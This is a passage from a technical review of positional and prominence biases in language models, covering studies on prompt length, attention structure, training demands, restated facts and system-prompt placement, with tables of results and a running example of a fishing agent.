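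The size of the effect depended heavily on the prompting method. Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 15.3 points when it answered with only a letter. Adding five example questions with their answers increased the gap to 56.9 points, possibly because the correct letters in the examples were unevenly distributed. Adding "Let's think step by step" without the examples reduced the gap to 5.1 points. The same sentence cut DeepSeek-V4's gap from 8.1 points to 1.5 but left GPT-5.2's at 3.6. Five examples of worked reasoning raised GPT-5.2's gap to 8.1 points.

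Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, and the smallest model was clearly more biased than the others. Among the others, however, size does not reliably predict bias. Averaged over four ways of asking in English, the gap was 3.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, some gaps were far larger in other languages. Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, while GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Testing GPT-5.2 only on English documents would not have revealed its large gap in Chinese.

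Picking a tool from a menu or a product from a page of results is more like the exam than the document test. The small gaps in finding documents are therefore weak evidence that position has little effect on agents making these choices.

### What changes as the prompt gets longer

The standard test uses about 3,000 tokens, but an agent's prompt can be far longer. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to prompts of 128,000 tokens and placed the answer at six evenly spaced depths. In general, the models did best when the answer was near the end. Some still did better with the answer at the beginning than in the middle, but in long prompts the reverse was often true. This pattern differs from the U-shaped curve reported in 2023, and it would make the start of a long prompt a poor place for a fact.

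Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They measured the length of a prompt as a share of the model's context window, which is the most text the model can handle:

relative length = tokens in the prompt / tokens in the context window

In tests by Veseli and colleagues, the effect of a fact's position depended on how much of the model's context window the prompt filled. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, placing a short relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant padding and filling between 6% and 100% of the window. The drop in accuracy for facts in the middle was largest when the prompt filled no more than half of the window. In longer prompts, accuracy for facts at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy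 for facts at the end did not fall in the same way. When Llama-3-70B's window was full, the model was most accurate with facts at the end and least accurate with facts at the beginning.

This would explain why studies with short prompts found a U and some with very long prompts didn't. In an agent loop like Codex's, the standing instructions stay at the start while the history grows after them. If the pattern holds, facts in those instructions have an advantage early in a task and lose it as the window fills. But Veseli and colleagues tested models with at most 70 billion parameters on small true-or-false puzzles, so the halfway point may not be the same for current agents. Some of the bias toward recent text seems to be built into models and appears even in short text. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured it in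 stretches of ten words, even after scrambling the words.

The same experiment shows that a failure to find a fact carries over into reasoning. Each puzzle came with a retrieval question and a reasoning question. For example, one text states that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states directly. The reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining the two statements. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82% of the reasoning questions correctly when it had answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and 38% when it had not. When retrieval succeeded, position affected reasoning much less, and for some models almost not at all.

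Veseli and colleagues infer that position affects reasoning mostly by affecting whether the model finds the fact. The evidence is good but not conclusive, since a model can get half of such questions right by guessing, and a confusing passage could make both answers wrong. Their puzzles also contain no conflicting evidence, so once the model has found the statements, logic determines the answer and position can't affect it further.

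### Position in practical retrieval systems

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds passages from a search system to a model's prompt. If models favour certain positions, putting the best passages there might help. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does.

They first reproduced the usual effect of position in controlled tests. With one relevant passage among four harmless ones, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy was lowest (79.0%) when the relevant passage came second and highest (82.7%) when it came fifth, next to the question. Across these tests, position changed accuracy by up to 5 points.

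They then moved a misleading passage through the prompt instead. They measured how distracting a passage is by telling the model to give no answer unless the text supports one:

distracting effect = 1 − Pr(the model declines to answer)

A highly distracting passage had an effect of 36% to 44% at the beginning or end of the prompt and 28% to 34% in the middle. Putting a passage at the beginning or end therefore increases the harm from distracting passages as well as the benefit from useful ones.

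This matters because search systems tend to rank both kinds highly. With the better search methods, more than 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten results. When Cuconasu and colleagues gave models the top five passages from a real search, no arrangement was significantly better than random order. Qwen 2.5 7B had 71.0% accuracy with random order and 71.7% with an order designed to put the best passages in the positions the model uses best. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 74.6% and 74.3%.

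Improving the search made far more difference than reordering the passages. With passages left in ranked order, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 51.2% using an older keyword method and 68.5% using a modern one that re-ranked its results. This suggests that a team with a mediocre search system should improve it before worrying about the order of the results. The experiments covered only short lists and factual questions, so they don't show that position is harmless in a long agent history.

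### When two reports conflict

A model can find every relevant fact and still give an answer that depends on the order in which the facts appear. Zhang and colleagues test this with their binder scenarios. The trusted record covers 10:00, the question concerns 14:00, and two reports support different locations, A and B. The researchers vary whether B's report describes 08:00 or 12:00 and, independently, which report comes first in the text.

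Event time is a good reason to change one's mind. A report about 08:00 is older than the trusted record, while a report about 12:00 could reveal that someone has since moved the binder. Text order says nothing about where the binder is. The two effects are:

event-time effect = Pr(choose B | B's report describes 12:00) − Pr(choose B | B's report describes 08:00)

text-order effect = Pr(choose B | B's report comes first) − Pr(choose B | A's report comes first)

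The text-order effect is positive when the model favours the report it reads first and negative when it favours the one it reads last.

| Model | Event-time effect (points) | Text-order effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 17.0 | 39.4 |

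Text order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol, while Qwen3.5-27B strongly favoured whichever report came last in the text. InternVL3.5-14B leaned towards the report that came first, and text order affected its answers more than the order of events did. Claude Opus 4.7 was unaffected by text order but didn't respond strongly to event time either.

In separate requests, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B what the trusted record said and which original observation each message came from. It answered correctly every time, so failed retrieval can't explain its result. It was also right every time when the researchers added a trusted record for 14:00 that resolved the question. Order affected its choice only when the evidence was inconclusive. That effect occurred even though the model could find the facts, whereas in the puzzles of Veseli and colleagues, finding the facts removed most of the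 position effect.

An average can hide how the effect of text order depends on the time a report describes. GPT-5.4's text-order effect was only 1.7 points in size when B's report described 08:00, but 26.0 points when it described 12:00. Presumably the 08:00 report was too outdated for the model to choose it in any position, while the 12:00 report was plausible enough that order could determine the choice.

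A model's sensitivity to order can also change with irrelevant text in the prompt. The sham text sharply reduced the order effect in Qwen3.5-27B but increased it from 16.7 to 34.9 points in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

The order of evidence also affects people, and whether they favour early or late items depends partly on whether they revise their opinion as they go or only at the end. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths) tests language models for the same pattern and finds that many differ from people. Researchers who use agents in place of human subjects therefore can't assume that an order effect in the simulation resembles the human one.

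### Advice on where to put a fact

Guo and Vosoughi recommend putting crucial information at the beginning of a prompt, keeping prompts short and offering two choices at a time where possible. The evidence for short prompts is fairly strong. In a test with ordinary search results, Liu and colleagues found that giving GPT-3.5-Turbo 50 documents instead of 20 improved its accuracy by only about 1.5% but made the prompt much longer.

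The advice to put crucial information first is harder to defend as a general rule. It would have helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 12.6 points higher with the answer in first place than in last, but would have made almost no difference to Claude-1.3. It looks wrong for the long prompts in *HELMET* and for the nearly full windows that Veseli and colleagues tested. Anthropic's description of its earlier models as more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context than at the start also counts against the advice. However, the document tests used facts, and a model could treat facts and instructions differently.

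Another common idea is to state important text twice. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the material. This worked very well in a lookup task, in which the model had to find one random identifier among 300 and return its partner. GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) went from 45.6% accuracy in the worst position to 100% with the repeated question. On the document test, repeating the question helped slightly when the answer came first and hurt slightly elsewhere. Anthropic has since removed much of this kind of repetition from Claude Code's instructions. That decision is consistent with the small gaps measured by Li and colleagues, although they didn't test Claude models or repeated instructions.

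When an agent must not miss a single fact in a long prompt, it is safer by default to put that fact near the end. The fishery notice belongs there if the experimenter mainly wants the agent to find it. This placement rule would work badly for two conflicting reports about the fish stock, because a model like Qwen3.5-27B might side with whichever report came last. It is better to run the agent with the reports in both orders and see whether its catch changes.

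## Why position matters inside the model

Researchers have two main explanations for why language models favour the start or the end of their prompts, though nobody designs them to. One is that the network's structure gives early and late tokens better routes to the output, even before training. The other is that training includes some tasks that reward remembering everything and others that reward remembering what came last. Both explanations have good evidence, but neither shows that a model must use information much better in some positions than in others.

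### Attention, the causal mask and position encoding

A language model passes the list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, from 12 in GPT-2 Small to 80 in Qwen2.5-72B. In each layer, a calculation called attention updates every token's numbers with information from other tokens. After the final layer, the model uses only the last token's numbers to choose the next token. When a fishing agent is about to name its catch, the word "scarce" in the prompt can affect the choice only if attention has carried information about it, in one or more steps, to the last token.

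For each token i, the model scores how well every available token j matches what token i needs, and turns these scores into weights:

weight of j for i = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over tokens 1 to i

The weights add up to 1. If 1,000 tokens have the same score, each gets a weight of 0.001. If one of them scores 10 points higher than the rest, its weight rises to about 0.96. A model that has learned to score tokens well can therefore pick out one relevant word from almost anywhere in its prompt. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

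The sum stops at token i because the causal mask gives every later token a weight of zero. Models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) treats the mask as a graph with one-way connections. Information from a token can reach only the tokens after it, which for the first token means all the others.

Matching by content alone ignores distance, so most models add a position encoding. A simple one, ALiBi, lowers a token's score by a fixed penalty for each token of distance. With a penalty of 0.1, a token ten places further back gets about 37% of the weight of an identical, nearer token. Qwen and Llama models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates the numbers used to compute each score by an angle that depends on position. RoPE also tends to favour nearby tokens.

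### Counting routes through four tokens

In a two-layer model with a four-token prompt, information from token 1 can reach token 4 through attention by four routes, because it can be at token 1, 2, 3 or 4 after the first layer. Token 2 has three routes, token 3 has two and token 4 has one. With a third layer, the counts become 10, 6, 3 and 1, so the early tokens' advantage grows with depth.

The last token has another advantage because its information can pass straight through every layer without mixing with anything else. Each layer keeps a token's existing numbers and adds the output of attention to them, which is called a residual connection.

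To turn the routes into shares of influence, suppose the model is untrained and gives every available token the same weight. Token 4 then gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4, token 3 gives each of the first three a weight of 1/3, and so on. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding up the routes gives:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes using attention in both layers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
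| Share of influence, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Share of influence, half attention and half residual | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The bottom row is a lopsided U. Its lowest point is token 3, immediately before the last token, and not the exact middle.

### The structural account

Wu, Wang and colleagues analysed the causal mask in this way in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), for networks with attention but no residual connections. They proved that the first token's share of the influence grows with depth until it has all of it. In the four-token example, its share passes 99% within ten layers. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens partly offset this. But trained models don't concentrate all influence on the first token, and Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy as an open problem.

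Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, added the residual connections and derived a formula for an untrained network reading a very long prompt:

ρ(x) = (1 − α)^H δ(1 − x) + Σ C(H, r) (1 − α)^(H − r) α^r [ln(1/x)]^(r − 1) / (r − 1)!, summed over r = 1 to H

- ρ(x) is the influence of the token at position x on the last token's final numbers.
- x is the position as a fraction of the prompt, from just above 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
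- H is the number of layers.
- α is the share of each layer's output that comes from attention, and 1 − α is the share that the residual connection carries over.
- r is the number of layers in which a route uses attention.
- C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose those r layers out of H.
- δ(1 − x) is a spike at the last token and zero everywhere else.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and (r − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to r − 1 (or 1 when r = 1).

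The term before the sum represents the last token's direct route, and the terms inside the sum represent the routes that use attention at least once. When r is 2 or more, ln(1/x) makes a term very large near the start of the prompt and small near the end.

Chowdhury tested the formula on a 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, with random weights by measuring how strongly each of 2,048 input tokens affected the output. The ranking of positions matched the formula almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), and removing RoPE barely changed it. The U remained in the trained version of the model, where its highest point was about 1,000 times its lowest, compared with about 100 times before training. Training also spread the peak at the end over the final 10–15% of tokens and added spikes at the boundaries between documents, so the model had clearly learned to respond to content, but influence was still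 lowest in the middle.

However, the formula does not always produce a U. In the four-token example with α at one half, ten layers give shares of 87%, 9%, 2% and 1%, so the last token loses its advantage. If attention supplies only a tenth of each layer's output, the shares are 25%, 16%, 13% and 46%, which form a U again. The shape therefore depends on how much each layer mixes tokens, which has to be measured in real models.

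Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured how information mixes between tokens in ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. In their theory, the causal mask shifts influence towards the start of the prompt, while residual connections and position encodings that favour recent tokens shift it towards the end. They used the measured mixing to predict how influence varies with position in each model, and compared the prediction with how much small changes to each token affected the output. Most of the curves were U-shaped, with more influence at the start and end than in the middle. On average, the predicted influence was misplaced by 9% of the prompt's length, compared with 62% when the theory left out residual connections.

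The researchers also made the output of attention 20% weaker or stronger in six models and predicted how influence at the two ends of the prompt would shift. The predicted direction was right in all 24 comparisons, although four of the shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. This is better evidence than a matching curve, because they made the predictions before taking the measurements. But the main tests used prompts of only 256 tokens, and the researchers leave open how the curve relates to a model's success in finding facts.

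### The training account

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue that position effects are partly an adaptation to what a model has to remember. They trained GPT-2 Small (about 124 million parameters), GPT-2 Large (about 774 million) and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights. Each task had 100,000 training sequences, which in the memory tasks were lists of 64 random nouns.

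In the free recall task, the model had to repeat a whole list of nouns in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the running span task, it had to repeat only the last one to seven nouns, so it always needed the final noun but needed the seventh from the end only about one time in seven. A combined task required both.

Free recall produced primacy mainly in the order of the answers, as all three models recalled nearly every noun but tended to begin with the first one and work forwards. Running span produced recency. With the combined task, the accuracy of both GPT-2 models became U-shaped. Llama still recalled almost everything, but now tended to start its answers from either the beginning or the end of the list.

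A task about recent items would understandably teach recency, but it is less obvious why a task that treats all positions equally would produce primacy. Salvatore and colleagues suspected the causal mask, so they tested free recall in two other kinds of network. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, also showed primacy. T5, which reads the list in both directions, was about equally likely to start recalling from any position in the list. These results support their suspicion, but the networks also differ in other ways.

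They got similar results from a task closer to ordinary language-model training, in which the model saw part of a sequence of symbols and had to fill in what followed. Accuracy was near-perfect when questions were drawn evenly from the sequence or mostly from its end. Mixing the two kinds of question produced a U-shaped accuracy curve in the GPT-2 models and a much shallower one in Llama. These experiments show that mixed demands can create a U, but not that ordinary training text mixes them in the proportions needed to produce one.

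The two accounts are compatible, because architecture gives the model a starting bias and training can strengthen it, weaken it or work around it. They differ in emphasis, since Chowdhury attributes recency to residual connections and Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to what the task demands.

### Attention sinks

A head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to it. A common explanation is that such heads learn to put the spare weight on the first token, whatever that token happens to be. The result is called an attention sink. Salvatore and colleagues identify sinks with a score, which for token k in a prompt of T tokens is:

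sink score = (sum of the weights that tokens k to T give to token k) / (T − k + 1)

They looked for heads that gave the first token over 80% of their attention on average. They then disrupted attention in the layers containing these heads and tested the models again.

Free recall fell across the whole list, most of all at the first noun. Disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses. Running span showed no significant change. In the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve, while Llama got worse only near the beginning of the list. Sinks therefore seem to help these models recall a whole list, even though the first token's content is usually unimportant. The experiment can't isolate the sink completely, because disrupting a whole layer also affects whatever else that layer does. In the symbol task with evenly drawn questions, accuracy didn't fall significantly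 for Llama, the largest model.

### Position effects layer by layer

Rahimi and colleagues examined how position effects change across layers in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They slid a ten-word window along a text so that each word occupied every position. At each layer, they estimated how much each position contributed to the model's prediction of the next word.

If position made no difference, the last two words would contribute 20%, but they contributed about 30–40% in early layers. Their share rose with depth until the final word contributed almost everything. The contribution of the first two words peaked in early layers, at over 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and then fell. The recency effect was stronger for words such as "the" and "of", while the primacy effect was stronger for nouns and verbs.

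This need not contradict the structural account, in which depth favours the first token. That account traces influence back to the token where it started, while Rahimi and colleagues measure where the useful information is at each layer. Attention can copy an early fact into the last token's numbers, and from then on the fact counts as a contribution from the last position. Recency in the final layer therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the beginning of the prompt. The prompts were also very short, at ten words, although the middle did become weaker when the researchers tried 50.

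### An attempt to correct the bias

One remedy for attention that favours certain positions is to measure the bias and subtract it. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tried this on an existing method that rearranges documents. The method measures how much attention each document gets as the model begins its answer, moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and repeats this five times. The researchers suspected that the repetition was needed only because position distorted the measurements, in which case correcting the distortion would make one round enough.

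Their correction relies on the fact that nearly all the documents in the prompt are irrelevant. The average attention that irrelevant documents get at each position shows the bias, which the researchers then subtract from each document's score or divide it by. They tested this on 600 questions, each with about 28,000 tokens of documents, using two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Accuracy | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
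|---|---|---|
| Original order | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One round | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One round with correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five rounds | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction had nothing left to fix in the first model, because a single ordinary round already moved the relevant document to position 165 out of 166 on average. The second model strongly favoured recent text. The correction helped there, but it closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five. That figure may be too high, because the settings were chosen using the same questions. An automated research system designed and ran the study, with human review.

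Tang and colleagues didn't determine what else the extra rounds contribute. One possibility is that a model barely processes a relevant document in a bad position, so the document's attention score contains little information to recover. Moving the document closer to the end gives the model a better chance to recognize it in the next round, which subtracting an average can't do.

### Is the bias inevitable?

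Chowdhury calls the effect "a structural inevitability" of these networks but also says that it may not be insurmountable. The second claim is weaker and easier to defend. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) conclude that neither the causal mask alone nor residual connections alone force a U-shaped curve. They give sufficient conditions for one, but a trained model may not meet them.

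Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample with three tokens. The last token gives 98% of its attention to the middle token, which gives 99% of its attention to itself. With moderate mixing, the middle token has about 84% of the influence, even though the network has both a causal mask and residual connections. Training could produce this pattern whenever the middle token is the one that matters.

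The free-recall experiment also suggests that position effects are not inevitable. All three models had causal masks and residual connections, yet they recalled nearly all 64 nouns once they were trained to do so. A list of 64 nouns is far shorter than an agent's prompt, so this doesn't show that the same training would work on a full-length prompt.

Results for Qwen3-8B suggest that a model can have a clear position bias internally but only a small one in its answers. Herasimchyk and colleagues found a U-shaped influence curve in the base version, before its training as an assistant. Li and colleagues measured a position gap of only 3.5 points in English. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and probably different versions of the model. But the influence curve averages over ordinary text, where most tokens have little effect on the next word. A question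 gives the model something specific to match, and a strong enough match can outweigh a poor position.

### How written reasoning changes the effect

The model's own output can also counteract the bias. Suppose the fishery notice is in the middle of a long prompt, and the agent writes "the notice says fish are scarce" before stating how much it will catch. The model can now use this copy of the fact near the end of the text. The network is still biased, but its answer may no longer depend on where the notice was.

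This could explain why the DeepSeek models were less sensitive to position in thinking mode, since comparing documents in writing involves restating facts. Li and colleagues didn't test whether restating caused the difference. The same explanation would fit Veseli and colleagues' finding that position had much less effect on reasoning once a model had found the fact.

A restated fact may also be effective wherever it appears in the reasoning. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025), researchers inserted a misleading hint into the reasoning of R1-Llama-8B, a small thinking model. The hint changed the answer 60.2% of the time when placed at the beginning of the reasoning and 66.5% when placed at the end. But the model can only restate a fact it has found.

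Written reasoning is less obviously useful when the bias affects a choice between options that the model has already read and understood. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how far the order of the options swayed four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning first. On its scale, zero means no position bias and the sign gives the direction:

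| Estimated position bias | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

Reasoning increased the position bias in all four models. It also generally made their choices less random, which may account for some of the increase. The paper suggests that a model may justify the option its position bias already favours. In Qwen 3 8B, reasoning also reversed the direction of the bias, so a correction based on measurements without reasoning would make the error worse in an agent that reasons. These are small models, and larger thinking models may behave differently.

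## How prominence, wording and channel change a fact's influence

Besides moving a fact, a designer can make it more prominent by repeating it, formatting it, spelling it out or putting it in a message with more authority. Most of these methods also change something else. Repeating a fact just before a decision can greatly increase its influence on some models, and telling the model how to weigh the fact can have a larger effect. The choice between system prompt and user message often matters less than the fact's position in the text.

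### Five methods and their side effects

Suppose the fishery prompt mentions the scarce fish once, about halfway through.

| Method | Example in the fishery | What else it tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the fact | A second copy of the notice above the request for a catch | Length, and position, because the copy is closer to the decision |
| Putting it in an organized record | "Stock: scarce" under a heading, beside the lake's capacity | Layout, and often position |
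| Stating it outright | "Fish are scarce" in place of a list of shrinking catches | How much the model has to infer |
| Telling the model how to weigh it | "Consider the state of the stock when you choose" | Adds an instruction |
| Changing the channel | Moving the notice from the user's message to the system prompt | Authority, and usually position |

Telling an agent how to weigh a fact adds new content to the prompt, so it does more than make the fact salient. But the other methods may work partly by implying the same instruction. An agent that reads the notice twice has some reason to infer that whoever wrote the prompt wants the agent to take it into account.

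### Restating facts, with and without a rule

Zhang and colleagues tested three of these methods on all 500 of their scenarios, using three Qwen models. They left the scenario and the question alone and inserted a block of text just before the question. The five versions were:

- **Original text:** no added block.
- **Sham:** source labels and filler about as long as the organized record, with no relevant facts.
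- **Restatement:** one paragraph repeating the relevant facts, including how reliable each source had been and when each event took place.
- **Organized record:** the same facts, arranged by source.
- **Record and rule:** the organized record, followed by a short paragraph on weighing evidence.

The rule required the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether the reports were independent and when the events happened. It was the same in every scenario and did not favour any answer. The table gives the swap effect when the two sources exchange track records.

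| Swap effect (points) | Original | Sham | Restatement | Organized record | Record and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts in a plain paragraph raised Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organizing them into a record lowered it by 0.4 points, and adding the rule raised it by 39.2. In Qwen3.6-27B, the organized record did 4.2 points better than the paragraph, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for their 48 planned comparisons. If they had compared only the organized record with the original text, they might have credited the layout with Qwen3.5-27B's 24-point gain, which the plain paragraph also produced.

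Qwen3.5-9B ignored source history in every version, although it could usually name the more reliable source when asked. It evidently did process the added text, because with the rule, its response to whether two reports came from independent evidence rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points. The rule also included an instruction not to decide based on text order alone, but the order effect barely changed, from 26.5 to 26.1 points.

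Making several facts prominent at once can increase the influence of some and reduce that of others. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts raised the effect of event time from 52.0 to 82.8 points but lowered the effect of independent evidence from 59.4 to 44.8. Adding the rule to the record brought event time down to 70.5 and independent evidence up to 73.4. Because the model must pick one of two answers, increasing one fact's influence can reduce another's.

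In an earlier run on 300 scenarios, the researchers added only a restatement of how many times each source had been right. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect from 0.3 to 21.7 points, but the newer Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 0.0, even though it identifies the better source almost every time.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from repetition. The source histories normally appear near the start of the prompt, and the added block put a copy directly above the question. The copy may also have been easier to use, since Qwen3.5-27B had trouble working out both sources' exact scores from the original text. Putting the block at the top of the prompt would separate the effect of repetition from that of position, but none of the five versions did this.

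### What added text does on its own

The sham had little effect on how the models used source history, so the gain from restatement must depend on what the added paragraph said. The pattern was different for the effect of text order, where a positive number again means that the model favoured the report it read first.

| Text-order effect (points) | Original | Sham | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
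| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7 | 34.9 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −41.8 | −16.0 | −6.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −26.7 | −11.7 | −3.3 |

Restating the relevant facts reduced the effect of order on Qwen3.5-27B by 35.2 points, nearly eliminating it. However, the sham control, which used irrelevant text of similar length, accounts for 25.8 of those points.

The sham moved all three models 15 to 26 points towards the report they read first, although this looks like a benefit in two models and a harm in the third. A likely reason is that the added block separates the last report from the question, so that report loses the advantage of being close to it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, their sham was itself a change of position. Compared with the sham, the restated facts had a much smaller but consistent benefit, bringing the order effect 8 to 9 points closer to zero in every model.

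### Stating a fact instead of implying it

A prompt can contain everything needed to work out a fact without stating it. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) built a game to test whether large models infer such a fact. The player repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which pays a point, and a source reports the result. After four rounds the reports reverse, either because the payoffs have swapped or because the source has started reporting the opposite of the truth. The player can't tell which from the reports alone.

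The prompt therefore includes an independent check of one round. If the option paid 0 points and the source reported 0, the source is honest, because under the rules a source that starts lying never stops. Another version of the prompt replaces the check with a statement that the payoffs swapped and the source didn't start lying. The models had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning.

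| Correctly called the source honest after the payoffs swapped | Inferred from the check | Stated outright |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75.8% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.8% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.3% | 74.2% |

Stating the fact outright raised accuracy by 20 to 47 points. The models tested were older and worked without a scratchpad, and a thinking model could presumably work out the answer before choosing. Stating the fact outright should therefore help most when an agent has to act at once.

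The advantage also appeared when the models had to make a choice that depended on the fact. In separate prompts, they had to say which of two new options paid. If the source was lying, the option that paid was the one it had reported as the loser. Even on histories where the Qwen models had correctly identified the source as a liar, they followed its report more than 80% of the time. When the prompt stated outright what had happened, accuracy on this question was about 99%.

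Adding evidence for a stated fact can reduce that fact's influence. In games where nothing had changed, Llama called the source honest 96.1% of the time when told in the prompt that the source was honest. When Nik Khah added a check that agreed with the source's report, the figure fell to 70.7%.

The style of the text also mattered, even though each history came in four styles that gave the same facts. After a payoff swap, Qwen2.5-32B recognized the honest source 100% of the time in narrated prose but 40.6% in meeting minutes. An experimenter who tested only one style could have reported either a perfect score or a severe failure.

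### A reminder that barely worked

The same models were far too ready to call an honest source a liar. Nik Khah suspected that they weren't considering that the payoffs might have swapped instead, so he added a line telling them that this happened about as often as sources started lying. He decided in advance that a gain of 10 points would suggest a bias that a reminder could shift, while a gain below 5 would suggest that the models weren't considering a payoff swap at all.

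When the payoffs had swapped and the source was honest, the line changed accuracy by −8.6 points in Qwen2.5-32B, 0.0 in Qwen2.5-72B and +2.7 in Llama. Irrelevant details had far larger effects. For example, checking round 6 instead of round 5 lowered accuracy in the honest cases by about 33 to 35 points in Qwen2.5-72B.

Nik Khah points out that the line mentions lying as well as swapping, so it may have reinforced the suspicion it was supposed to reduce. A more basic problem is that the check already settles whether the source is honest, so a model that understands the check has no use for a general statement about how often sources lie. The models needed help applying the evidence, but the line drew attention to a possibility instead. The null result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a designer repeated the decisive fact itself.

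### Prompts that change which evidence a model selects

A designer can also tell a model what to look for. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models a claim and a set of relevant and irrelevant sentences. Each model had to decide whether the sentences supported the claim, refuted it or left it open, and list the sentences it relied on. Only the instructions varied. Some were neutral, some told the model to identify evidence before judging, and others directed its attention to supporting or refuting evidence.

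Mistral-7B responded most clearly. The evidence score below runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the model selects the right sentences and few others.

| Mistral-7B | Neutral | Evidence first | Support | Refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims identified | 70.7% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 37.7% |
| Refuted claims identified | 10.8% | 10.2% | 6.0% | 29.9% |
| Evidence score | 0.601 | 0.620 | 0.618 | 0.522 |
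| Irrelevant-evidence rate | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 8.4% |

When asked for refuting evidence, Mistral got better at spotting false claims, but it missed many more true ones and relied on irrelevant sentences far more often. Asking for evidence first helped little. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, it cut the irrelevant-evidence rate from 2.2% to 1.0% but also reduced the share of refuted claims identified from 91.6% to 80.2%.

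Kim and colleagues interpret these shifts as changes in which information is central to the decision. The results fit that reading but don't establish it, because an instruction to look for refuting evidence also hints at the verdict. The instruction might have led Mistral to use different sentences, which then changed its verdict, or it might have pushed Mistral towards "refuted" first, and Mistral then picked sentences to match. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change the sentences and see whether the verdict changed.

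### System prompt or user message

The system prompt has priority over the user's message, so it seems natural to expect a fact placed there to have more influence. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested this with demographic information and six commercial models from 2024. They told each model who the user was, for example a Christian or a socialist, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The model then described 50 demographic groups. For each group, a sentiment classifier measured how much the tone depended on the audience:

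spread = highest negative-sentiment score for any audience − lowest score for any audience

For every model except GPT-4o-mini, which showed almost no difference, the average spread was larger with the identity in the system prompt than in the user's message. The gap was widest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335. That model wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described centrists neutrally when the same identity was in the user's message.

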